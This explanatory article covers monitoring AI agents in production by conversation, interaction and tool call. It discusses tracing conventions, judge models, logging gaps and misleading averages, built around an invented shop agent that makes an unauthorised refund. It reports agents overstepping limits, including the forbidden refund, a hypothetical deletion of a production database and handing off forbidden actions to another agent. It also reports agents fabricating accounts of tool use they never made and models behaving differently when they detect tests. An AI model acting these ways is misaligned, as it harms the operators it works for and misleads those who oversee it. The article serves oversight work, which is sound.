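# Monitoring AI agents in production by conversation, interaction and tool call

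## What does it mean to monitor an agent by conversation, interaction and tool call?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls outside software to carry it out and reads the result. Monitoring an agent means recording what it does for real users and checking the record for problems, while the agent works or afterwards. The record has three levels. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, including its arguments and the result. An interaction is one request from the user and everything the agent does until it replies. A conversation is the whole exchange, whether a person or a scheduled job started it.

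Operators of ordinary software check whether a service is up, how fast it responds and whether it throws errors. Engineers writing for the CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software body) found these checks too narrow after running agents in production for months. Their agents got stuck in loops or produced plausible but slightly wrong output, all without crashing. This is a practitioners' account rather than a measurement, but it explains why people who run agents want to read what the agents did as well as count events.

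### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software puts the instructions, the tool list and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which returns control to the user.

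Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, which other code executes, so every action that affects the world passes through a point where software can log or refuse it. The model's share of the work can still go wrong when the tools work perfectly. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this share orchestration: picking the tools and the items to use them on, choosing the sequence, deciding when it has enough, and combining the results into an answer.

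An early mistake can easily affect later steps in this loop. When a user sends a second message, Codex includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt, so a wrong document that the agent fetched early on is still in the prompt. The prompt can also get very long, since a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

### The levels under other names

Every tool call belongs to one interaction, and every interaction belongs to one conversation. Companies that sell monitoring software mostly agree on this structure but use different names for it.

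In *Agent details*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a session groups related interactions from one user or workflow, a trace is the complete record of one request, and a span is a single operation within that request. AWS also counts each query to the model as a span, so spans include more than tool calls. In Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO*, entries in the agent log are linked to a session, an interaction and an interaction step. But Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* divides a session into "turns" and uses "interaction" loosely for the whole session.

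Grafana, another vendor, uses a smaller unit than the interaction. In its *Browse and debug conversations*, the main unit inside a conversation is the "generation", meaning one query to the model and its output. An agent that makes two tool calls one after the other and then replies has gone through three generations within one interaction. Each generation's score therefore covers only part of the user's request, which matters when comparing figures from different products.

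Where a conversation starts and ends is also partly a matter of convention. AWS detects sessions with a timeout, 15 minutes by default. If a customer spends 20 minutes looking for a receipt, their next message may start a new session, and a monitor would then evaluate each half of the conversation separately.

A company cannot always choose the level at which it monitors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources of data from live use. The first is Anthropic's public interface for developers, which handles requests from thousands of customers' agents. Anthropic has no reliable way to join those requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and judged each in isolation. The second is Claude Code, its own coding agent, which provided whole sessions, but only from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. The isolated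 calls showed what kinds of action agents take across many industries, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell from these calls whether the actions were real. For example, it did not know whether anyone executed the financial trades that Claude ordered, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were tests. The sessions showed how long agents work between a request and a reply. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes by early January 2026, so a single verdict on one of the longest stretches would have to cover a lot of behaviour.

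### An example with seven tool calls

In an invented example, a shop's service agent handles one conversation about in-ear headphones. The shop classes them as hygiene goods, which can't be refunded under its rules once the customer has opened the packet. Its rules for electronics allow a refund within 30 days of delivery.

| Interaction | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One: the customer asks for help with an order | 1. Find the customer | Customer record |
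| | 2. Find the order | One pair of in-ear headphones, €60 |
| Two: the customer has opened and worn the headphones and wants the money back | 3. Fetch the refund rules for electronics | Refund allowed within 30 days |
| | 4. Check the delivery date | Twelve days ago |
| | 5. Pay a refund of €60 | Paid |
| Three: the customer asks whether the money is on its way | 6. Read the refund status | In progress |
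| | 7. Send a confirmation | Sent |

The customer is pleased, and the case closes as resolved. All seven tool calls ran without errors. But the agent looked up the rules for the wrong product type in call 3, and in call 5 it paid out money that it should have kept under the correct rules.

Monitoring by conversation checks whether the agent served the user. Judging by Google Cloud's *Monitoring dashboard*, which covers customer-service agents, the shop's managers would see one session, three turns, no escalation to a human, a tool failure rate of zero, a positive sentiment score and, most likely, the outcome "Successfully resolved". All of this is accurate, and no single interaction or tool call could show it, because after the second interaction the customer was still wondering where the money was. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, also scores whether an agent met all of the user's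 goals in a session.

The interaction is the level at which to judge whether the agent handled a request properly. Interaction two contains the customer's message about opened in-ear headphones, a lookup of the electronics rules, a date check and a payment. A reader who knows the shop's product classes can see that the agent used the wrong document for these headphones and based the payment on it. The same reader can also see that the agent did nothing wrong in interactions one and three.

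The shop's rules permit or forbid individual payments, so checking whether an action was allowed means checking a single tool call. The record of call 5 holds an order number, an amount and the word "paid", but not the product class or the rules the agent had read, so a check on this call has to look up both. Call 3 is harder to catch on its own, because reading a page of rules is never forbidden. Splunk runs one check for tools that fail and another for whether the agent picked a suitable tool. Call 3 passes both, because the tool worked and was the right one, but the agent gave it the wrong argument. AWS's evaluators for single tool calls are closer to what this case needs, because they cover the parameters as well as the choice of tool. There are separate methods for deciding whether call 3 or call 5 caused the trouble.

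### Errors, failures and misbehaviour

A technical error is a software fault, such as a tool timing out, rejecting its arguments or returning nothing. A failed task means the agent did not do what the user asked. Misbehaviour is an action against the user's intent or the operator's rules, whether or not the agent has anything like a bad motive. These problems do not always occur together, and a record that captures one can miss the others.

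Someone who checks only the recorded status can miss even technical errors. In an example trace that Salesforce (2026) published on its developer blog, an automated flow returned "OK", but the action that had started it failed because a database lookup inside the flow found no matching account. The agent then carried on with a fallback step. Grafana similarly warns its users that a tool result can report an error even when the recorded status is OK.

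Tasks also fail when the tools work. Ajenifujah and colleagues tested six models in July 2026 on questions about a series of factory welds, such as which of eight welding cycles showed the most tool wear. They replayed the records of 72 attempts and found 15 failures, all in orchestration. Agents skipped cycles, loaded every cycle at once and then named the first on the list, or invented arguments for a tool that takes none and answered despite the errors. The researchers computed the correct answers from the same tools the agents used, so their test could hardly have attributed the failures to anything but orchestration. It does show that an agent can reach a wrong answer from correct readings, and that the records were good enough to find out how.

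For misbehaviour, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, offer a usable definition. They study agents that operate a computer through its screen, and they call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

- it serves the user's instruction, and not some other directive, such as text that an attacker planted on a web page;
- it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences;
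- one can reasonably read it as contributing to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

An action is misaligned if it breaks any of the three conditions. A clumsy, exploratory or unsuccessful action can still be aligned if it is a genuine attempt, so call 3 in the shop is only a mistake. Call 5 serves the customer's instruction and contributes to the task, but it is misaligned because it breaks one condition, the second only, as the shop had not authorised the payment. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was doing what the user wanted would miss it.

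People can apply such a definition fairly consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 steps for Ning and colleagues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They labelled 1,000 of the steps misaligned, but that share is not an estimate of the rate in live agents, because the researchers had kept only runs in which an attack succeeded and had spliced deviations into many of the rest.

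It also matters whether the problem is limited to one action or extends to the agent's goal. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has permission to fix a full disk and deletes the production database. The paper calls this "capability misuse" if the agent was still trying to free up space, since it took one improper action in pursuit of a legitimate goal. It would be "task drift" if the agent had abandoned the storage problem and was now trying to destroy data. The forbidden refund is closest to capability misuse, because the agent kept working on the customer's problem and six of its seven calls broke no rule.

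Scores that record only success or failure leave all this out. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. The cases they collect from benchmarks include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

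Telling a mistake from misbehaviour requires reading the transcript, and a busy agent produces more transcripts than people can read. Operators therefore often use a model judge, a language model that reads a transcript and rates it or looks for faults. AWS offers such judges alongside checks written in ordinary code. Code checks are cheap and give the same answer every time, which suits questions such as whether a refund exceeded €100. A judge can handle looser questions, such as whether the agent explained the outcome clearly, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that judges cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts. The guide also advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each quality. Published figures for judges may measure consistency rather than accuracy. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop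 Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, a judge sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type, and its results agreed across repeated runs at a kappa of 0.928. A judge that misread the shop's rules in the same way every time would score just as well, and the benchmark relied on spot-checks to compare the judge with human judgement.

### Monitoring in use and testing before release

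Developers test agents before release on cases they have written themselves. Monitoring is any measurement made after a system enters "at least partial working operation", as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. They argue for monitoring because tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, and because a model may respond differently to the same input on another occasion. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests.

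A large advantage of testing is that the author of a test knows the right answer. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives example checks for a support agent handling a refund. The ticket must end as resolved and the refund as processed. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. A model judge must also find that the agent based its reply on the policy it fetched. The shop's agent fetched the wrong policy, but it would still pass that last check because it based its reply on what it fetched. It would pass nearly all the other checks too, and all of them if finding the customer counts as verifying their identity.

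If a tester had chosen the opened headphones as a test case, they would have recorded "no refund" as the correct final state, and a check of the shop's accounts would have caught the payment. In production, nobody records the correct outcome in advance for each real customer. Anthropic counts this lack of a known right answer among the weaknesses of production monitoring. The customer's verdict wouldn't reveal the fault either, since the customer got the money and was happy. To find the fault, a monitor has to work out what should have happened from the order, the shop's rules and the agent's steps.

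## What must be recorded to trace an action back to a decision?

To find out why the shop's agent paid the refund, someone has to start from call 5 and work backwards. They need to know which request led to the payment, when the model decided on it and what the model had read by then. A plain list of events would be hard to use because a busy agent handles many conversations at once, and the list would mix them together. Monitoring software therefore usually stores an agent's work as traces, a format that engineers already used for ordinary software.

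### Traces and spans

A span is the record of one operation. It holds a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span of the larger operation it belongs to. It stores further details in named fields called attributes. A trace is a set of spans that descend from one root, linked to their parents in a tree.

When a customer's message arrives at the shop, the software opens a span for the agent's work on that request. Inside it, the software opens another span whenever it queries the model or runs a tool, and closes that span when the output arrives. Once the agent replies, the outer span closes too, and the trace of the interaction is complete. A conversation identifier links the traces of all interactions in one conversation:

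```
conversation conv-17
│
├── trace 1: invoke_agent shop_agent       span A, no parent
│     ├── execute_tool find_customer       call 1, parent A
│     └── execute_tool find_order          call 2, parent A
│
├── trace 2: invoke_agent shop_agent       span B, no parent
│     ├── execute_tool get_refund_rules    call 3, parent B
│     ├── execute_tool get_delivery_date   call 4, parent B
│     └── execute_tool pay_refund          call 5, parent B
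│
└── trace 3: invoke_agent shop_agent       span C, no parent
      ├── execute_tool get_refund_status   call 6, parent C
      └── execute_tool send_confirmation   call 7, parent C
```

The drawing leaves out the queries to the model. If the agent makes one tool call at a time, it queries the model ten times, so even this short conversation produces 20 spans.

The parent link of call 5 leads to span B, and so to the customer's message about the opened headphones, but not to the decision to pay. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such records. In the coding assistant example in its *Inside the LLM Call*, the model queries and tool executions are all children of the agent's span. The query in which the shop's agent chose to pay would likewise be beside the payment in the tree rather than above it. To connect the two, a reader needs their order in time or,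 better, an identifier that appears both on the tool's span and in the model's request for the call.

The tree also doesn't link the payment to call 3, where the agent fetched the rules it relied on. That dependence is visible only in the text given to the model before the decision, which included the rules for electronics.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these spans and attributes standard names, so that different monitoring products can read the same records. Each span must include the name of its operation. The most relevant names here are `invoke_agent` for an agent's work on a request, `chat` for a query to the model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Others cover creating an agent, retrieving documents and generating various kinds of content. As of late November 2026, the list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also included `invoke_workflow`,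 for a process that may involve several agents.

The conventions also rank the attributes by how strongly software is expected to supply them. The table combines the agent rules from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* with the tool rules from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Information | Attribute | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
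| Type of error | `error.type` | Required if the operation failed |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available |
| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required when available |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Identifier of the tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available |
| Arguments and result of the tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
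| Messages to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| Operator's instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |

Opt-in means that software should leave the field out unless the operator asks for it. With the default settings, the shop's record of call 3 would therefore show the tool's name and duration, and no error. It would not include the argument "electronics", the customer's message or the text of the rules. Nobody could find the fault from this trace. To find it, the shop would have needed to turn on content recording before the conversation.

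The conversation identifier can also be missing. OpenTelemetry asks for it only where it is readily available to the logging software, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may need to add it. The convention for tool calls does not list the identifier, so only the trace links a tool call to its conversation. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires the identifier on every span in a conversation. Without it, an operator can only judge tool calls one by one, as Anthropic had to do with its customers' tool calls.

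The conventions are still in "Development" status, so names can change. The old overview page now contains only a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*) that they have moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. In the meantime, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software to keep the older version of the conventions as the default and offer the newest one as an option. Two products that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore use different names for the same field. For example, an older product may still record the model's provider in `gen_ai.system`, which `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced.

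Products also differ in how much structure they export. According to OpenTelemetry, in May 2026 the coding assistant in VS Code exported traces, while Codex and Claude Code exported log events and metrics. Claude Code also had traces in a test version. An investigator who has only log events must rebuild the tree from identifiers and timestamps.

### Where, what and how to log

A common format does not determine which information is worth keeping. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies published since 2024. Of these, 16 propose ways of producing logs, and the survey compares them by where they log, what they log and how they capture it.

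A logging method can cover whole runs (execution), single model queries and tool calls (invocation), or exchanges between agents and other components (communication). It can record the context, inputs and results, metadata, and the agent's reasoning and permissions. The table applies these categories to the refund.

| Record | What the shop could not tell without it |
|---|---|
| Execution: which steps form one run | Whether the rules lookup and the payment served the same request |
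| Invocation: single queries and calls | Which step in interaction two went wrong |
| Communication: messages between agents | Which agent brought in the wrong rules, if several worked on the case |
| Context: the agents involved and their state | Which agent paid, and what it had stored about the order |
| Inputs and results | Which rules call 3 fetched |
| Metadata: times, tokens, costs | Whether the agent read the rules before or after it paid |
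| Reasoning: plans and stated grounds | Whether the agent misjudged the product class, or knew it and paid anyway |
| Permissions: what the agent was allowed to do | Whether the agent exceeded its authority, or the shop had given it too much |

Wang and colleagues found that methods commonly record inputs, outputs, metadata and context, but less often reasoning and permissions. They explain that software can observe an input or a duration directly, whereas someone has to expose the reasoning deliberately and attach the permissions to the action. OpenTelemetry's attribute list has a similar gap. It includes a count of the tokens (pieces of text) a model used for reasoning, but no field for the permissions under which a call ran.

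These gaps are hard to fill afterwards. Watson, one system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This can suggest where to look, but the result is still a guess about the decision. Some monitors read the reasoning that the agent wrote down, but that is the agent's own account, so an investigator still has to compare it with the calls the agent made.

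Most of the 16 methods capture information through code in the agent's own software, which gives them access to the context, but only in the parts of the system that contain such code. Other methods intercept traffic where the agent's software meets its tools or the operating system. AgentSight, for example, monitors encrypted connections and the core of the operating system without any change to the agent. These methods can catch actions that the agent's software never logged, but someone then has to work out which agent and which request each action belongs to. At the shop, a log kept at the connection to the payment company would show that €60 went out, but it might not show which conversation led to the payment. Only a few methods combine both approaches.

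The survey compares methods by what they record, but it does not measure how many faults investigators miss when a given field is absent. It is therefore more useful for identifying what a log may lack than for deciding which field a company should add first.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The agent's messages to the customer usually describe what it did, but these descriptions can be unreliable, so keeping only the messages is risky even though it would cost less. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows this by testing 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Apart from the calendar, these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program could work out what the agent should have reported. The models are old (they include GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash), and all of them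 are far behind the best models of late 2026.

Gurram counted a run as containing fabricated tool use if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer reported a tool's result or a completed action. The rate ranged from 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because this rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

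Much of the fabrication came from the software around the models. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without running the tool. That happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% with the model's native interface for tool calls. The rates therefore do not apply to other agents, especially current ones.

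A false account can look right to someone who reads only the answer, and that finding does carry over. Three people marked a sample of runs as correct or incorrect, using task descriptions that did not contain the right answers. In eight of these runs, the majority accepted a plausible result although the agent had run no tool. An automatic score based on matching words did far worse, rating Gemini-2.0-Flash correct in 63.4% of 306 runs. Gurram's program, which checked the tools called, the arguments, the resulting state and the reported values, rated it correct in 5.6%.

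If the shop's agent writes that it has refunded €60, the shop should look for a `pay_refund` span, which the code that runs the tool creates. A missing span suggests that the agent made up the refund, but only if every tool produces spans. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic logging does not cover.

Another of Gurram's experiments more closely resembles call 3, where the right tool received a valid but wrong argument. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument before running it, such as London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared 1,085 such runs, from seven of the models, with unaltered runs of the same tasks by the same models. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where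 the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger increase is only descriptive, because these pairs were selected by what happened after the change.

The agents rarely noticed that they had received data about the wrong city or patient. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 ended without the agent repeating the call with the correct argument, though in 152 of those it had asked for the right thing. Gurram could establish this because the logs held both the arguments the model wrote and those the tool received. An investigator with only the executed arguments would have blamed the model for choosing Manchester. The model's request alone would have shown a correct call, but not why the data that came back was wrong. At the shop, the agent itself chose "electronics", so both entries would agree and the fault would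 lie in the agent's choice.

Detailed records are of little use if the monitor checks them for the wrong thing. Gurram also tested a monitor that used only fixed rules. It withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned, and it took about 7 microseconds per run. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, by the word-matching score. Withholding the same number at random would have cut it to 37.1%. By the stricter program, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent had got 100 of those wrong in a separate run without the monitor. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong.

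The rule about tool errors also fired no more often on runs with a swapped argument than on unaltered runs, because a wrong argument of the right form causes no error. It would have let call 3 through for the same reason. Gurram suggests comparing each argument with the user's request, which would catch a wrong city or patient. At the shop, even this comparison would need extra information, because the customer asked about headphones and never mentioned a product class.

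### Breaks in the record

A log that contains every message may still mislead readers about what text the model received. Models can take in only a limited amount of text. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent System Operations* that many agents therefore keep a sliding window of recent text, which can push out early but important instructions. Other agents replace older messages with a summary.

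Suppose the shop's instructions said that in-ear headphones count as hygiene goods, and a summary left this out. An investigator who found the instruction at the top of the log would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it, when the model no longer had it while choosing the rules. To prevent this mistake, the log must contain the exact prompt sent to the model each time. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages is meant for this, but logging software may offer to shorten the messages, which would bring the problem back. Even a complete prompt doesn't prove that the model took the instruction into account, because models can overlook information in the middle of a long text.

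The record can also break where one agent hands work to another. The shop's agent might pass the case to a separate refund agent with the message "refund €60, the 30-day rule applies". The refund agent's log would show that it carried out its instruction properly, and the wrong lookup would be in another agent's log. Wang and colleagues point out that the record must preserve how the two agents are related, as well as what happens at each end of the exchange.

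Honeycomb tells its customers to give every agent its own name and to have the agent that hands over the work create the `invoke_agent` span for the agent it calls. In the shop, a reader could then trace the payment back to the handover and then to the service agent's request. Permissions also have to be passed on with each handover, since an agent that is not allowed to do something may otherwise get another agent to do it.

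The breaks between companies are the hardest to repair. The shop may rent its model from one firm, its agent software from another and its payment service from a third, each with its own logs. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. It also cites work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all agents at the same instant. Joining the logs can also raise legal problems, because they may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may rule out sharing too.

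These findings come from three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and from a review of 87 papers. They are good evidence that practitioners run into the problem, but they don't include a count of how often a split log left an incident unexplained. The passage on fragmented logging is short and is based on a brief remark from participants and a few papers.

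### The privacy cost of full content

The fields that explain the refund are also the most likely to hold personal data. Messages may contain names, addresses or health details, and the result of call 1 is a whole customer record. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it may include personal data, because storing it costs money, and because different people need access to operational data and to user data.

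Some privacy risk remains even when logs leave out content. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify a user, even if the identifiers in the log reveal nothing alone. Participants at their workshops asked how to review system logs without invading users' privacy, and the report offers no settled method.

OpenTelemetry describes two options besides recording no content. A company can put the content directly on the spans, which suits test systems or operators whose storage meets the applicable privacy rules. Or it can keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. The software can also pass content through the company's own filter before storing it.

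With such a filter, the shop could leave the argument "electronics" on the span of call 3, where any engineer could read it, because it identifies nobody. The customer's record and messages could go into the restricted store. Most checks would then run without personal data, and an investigator would open the restricted store only for a suspicious case. The investigator would need a working reference from the span to the stored data, but the conventions had not yet set a common way to write one before they moved to the new repository. A shop that buys its agent software and its monitoring from different vendors would have to agree on a format with both.

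## Why can an average look healthy while an agent misbehaves?

Nobody can read every trace, so the shop's staff will mostly look at aggregate metrics, which are single numbers that summarise many runs or calls, such as a success rate or a tool error rate. A tool error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread across conversations or how much harm they did, so agents that behave very differently can have the same rate.

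### Small error rates in long runs

Suppose 1% of tool calls fail, and each call fails independently of the others. The dashboard shows a 99% success rate however long the runs are, but about 40% of 50-call runs (1 − 0.99^50) contain at least one failed call. With 200 calls per run, the figure rises to about 87%.

A failed call doesn't always ruin a run, because the agent can often retry it. But if the 1% were calls with a wrong argument, like call 3 in the shop, the agent would see no error message and so have no prompt to retry.

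Failures usually aren't independent, so the tool error rate doesn't show how many runs are affected. Suppose 100 runs make 50 calls each and 50 calls fail in total, an error rate of 1%. If no run has more than one failure, half of the runs are affected. If each affected run has five failures, ten runs are affected. If all 50 failures occur in one run, only that run is affected.

Tests suggest that failures cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent built on GPT-4, now a very old model, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' written reasoning, where 8.9% of steps were wrong after an error and 3.1% after a correct step. Neither comparison proves that the first error caused the second, since a difficult situation can produce both.

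For the same average error rate, more runs are free of errors when errors cluster in the same runs than when they occur independently. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments. If segments failed independently, it would have passed 0.949^20, or about 35%, of 20-segment chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading for whole chains skips some checks on earlier segments. The paper also suggests that a model that handles the early segments of a session tends to handle the later ones.

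*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, found that reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would imply, and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone can't explain the drop, because at a fixed error rate it makes error-free runs more common, as *The Deterministic Horizon* also notes. A more likely explanation is that the error rate rises as runs get longer. To find out how many conversations had a failure, an operator should therefore count them rather than calculate the number from the error rate per call.

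### When the mix of calls changes

In another invented example, the shop compares the failures of two tools over two weeks.

| | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 80 of 8,000 calls (1.0%) | 144 of 9,600 calls (1.5%) |
| Refund tool | 200 of 2,000 calls (10%) | 60 of 400 calls (15%) |
| Both tools | 280 of 10,000 calls (2.8%) | 204 of 10,000 calls (2.04%) |

Both tools failed more often in week two, yet the overall failure rate fell from 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%) to 2.04% (0.96 × 1.5% + 0.04 × 15%). The overall rate is an average of the two tools' rates, weighted by each tool's share of calls. The share going to the less reliable refund tool fell from 20% to 4%, which outweighed the rise in both tools' failure rates. Perhaps fewer customers wanted refunds, or perhaps the agent had stopped giving refunds to people who were owed them.

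This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend disappears or reverses when you split the data into groups. It is named after Simpson, who wrote about it in a 1951 paper, though Pearson and Yule had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

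Splitting the figures by tool shows what happened at the shop. The staff could also apply week two's failure rates to week one's mix of calls, which gives 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.2%. Using the same mix for both weeks rules out a reversal like this. Google Cloud's dashboard would reveal the problem because it calculates a separate failure rate for each tool. But each tool's rate is still an average that could combine small refunds with large ones, or an old version of the agent with a new one. No one can check every possible split, so it makes sense to start with whatever has recently changed.

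The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of cases. Reversals may be more or less common in live traffic, which does not follow the simulations' assumptions. A shift in the traffic mix can also make a decline look smaller than it is without reversing it.

Averages can hide declines even when the mix of tasks stays the same. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, used it to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but it fell on 126 individual tasks. Some of these declines are probably noise,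 since only 164 of the 417 changes in either direction were statistically significant. Still, a shop that had installed the new version for its better average would want to know whether it had become worse at refunds.

### Rare acts with serious consequences

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 9,700 of 10,000 conversations. In 297 of the others it makes a small mistake that costs €5, and in each of the remaining three it pays €20,000 to the wrong account. In this invented example, the success rate is 97%. Without the three large payments it would have been 97.03%, yet those payments make up about 98% of the money lost. If the software counted those three conversations as successes because the customers were happy, the payments would not lower the rate at all.

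*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found between 3 and 14 test runs that counted as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. Each of these runs raises the success rate as much as any other success. There are too few of them to estimate how often this happens in live use.

Operators should therefore report serious acts separately, with their number and severity. The shop's report would list three payments to wrong accounts, totalling €60,000. Reported only as an average, the same loss would be about €6 per conversation, which looks like a routine expense.

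A count of zero can also mislead. If a serious act occurs in 3 of 10,000 conversations, someone who reads a random sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of seeing one. Milletarì and Kundu likewise warn that a task with no failures in the test runs may still have a failure rate above zero. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 tries without a failure.

### Success once and success every time

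A single success rate also hides whether an agent is consistent. Researchers measure this by giving it the same task several times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task that the agent solves with probability p, and with independent tries, they are:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Two invented agents each average a 60% success rate over ten tasks. Agent A has a 60% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same six and never solves the other four. Given three tries at each task, their results differ widely.

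| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in three tries | 93.6% | 60% |
| Three successes in three tries | 21.6% | 60% |

An operator could send agent B's four impossible tasks to a human and rely on the agent for the rest. Agent A could fail at any task at any time. But agent A would be the better choice for work such as code that must pass a set of tests, where it can retry and a reliable check can pick out the correct attempt. Retrying is less useful for refunds, because a wrong payment may have left the account before the second try.

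The same contrast appears between two real models that Li and colleagues tested 20 times on each of their 507 tasks.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 360 (71.0%) | 476 (93.9%) |
| Tasks solved all 20 times | 231 (45.6%) | 68 (13.4%) |

The simulated customers varied their wording between tries, so some of the inconsistency came from the agent responding to different messages. This variation makes the test more like real service, although the simulated customers were always cooperative.

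Published pass^k figures depend on how researchers calculate them. If an agent solves a task in 15 of 20 tries, the simple estimate of its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or 42.2%. Another method is to count the ways to pick three of the 20 tries. Of the 1,140 ways, 455, or 39.9%, contain only successes. The simple estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful try more than once. Li and colleagues use it anyway, since the other method gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes. They therefore report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it solved only 13.4% of the tasks every time. With either method, researchers have to calculate the figure for each task and then average. Raising the overall success rate to the power k would give agent B 21.6% instead of 60%.

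Large gaps between the two measures are common. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three tries instead of at least one. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run. The shop can't measure consistency on the same request directly from live records, because each customer's request happens once. It would have to rerun requests in a test system or compare groups of very similar ones.

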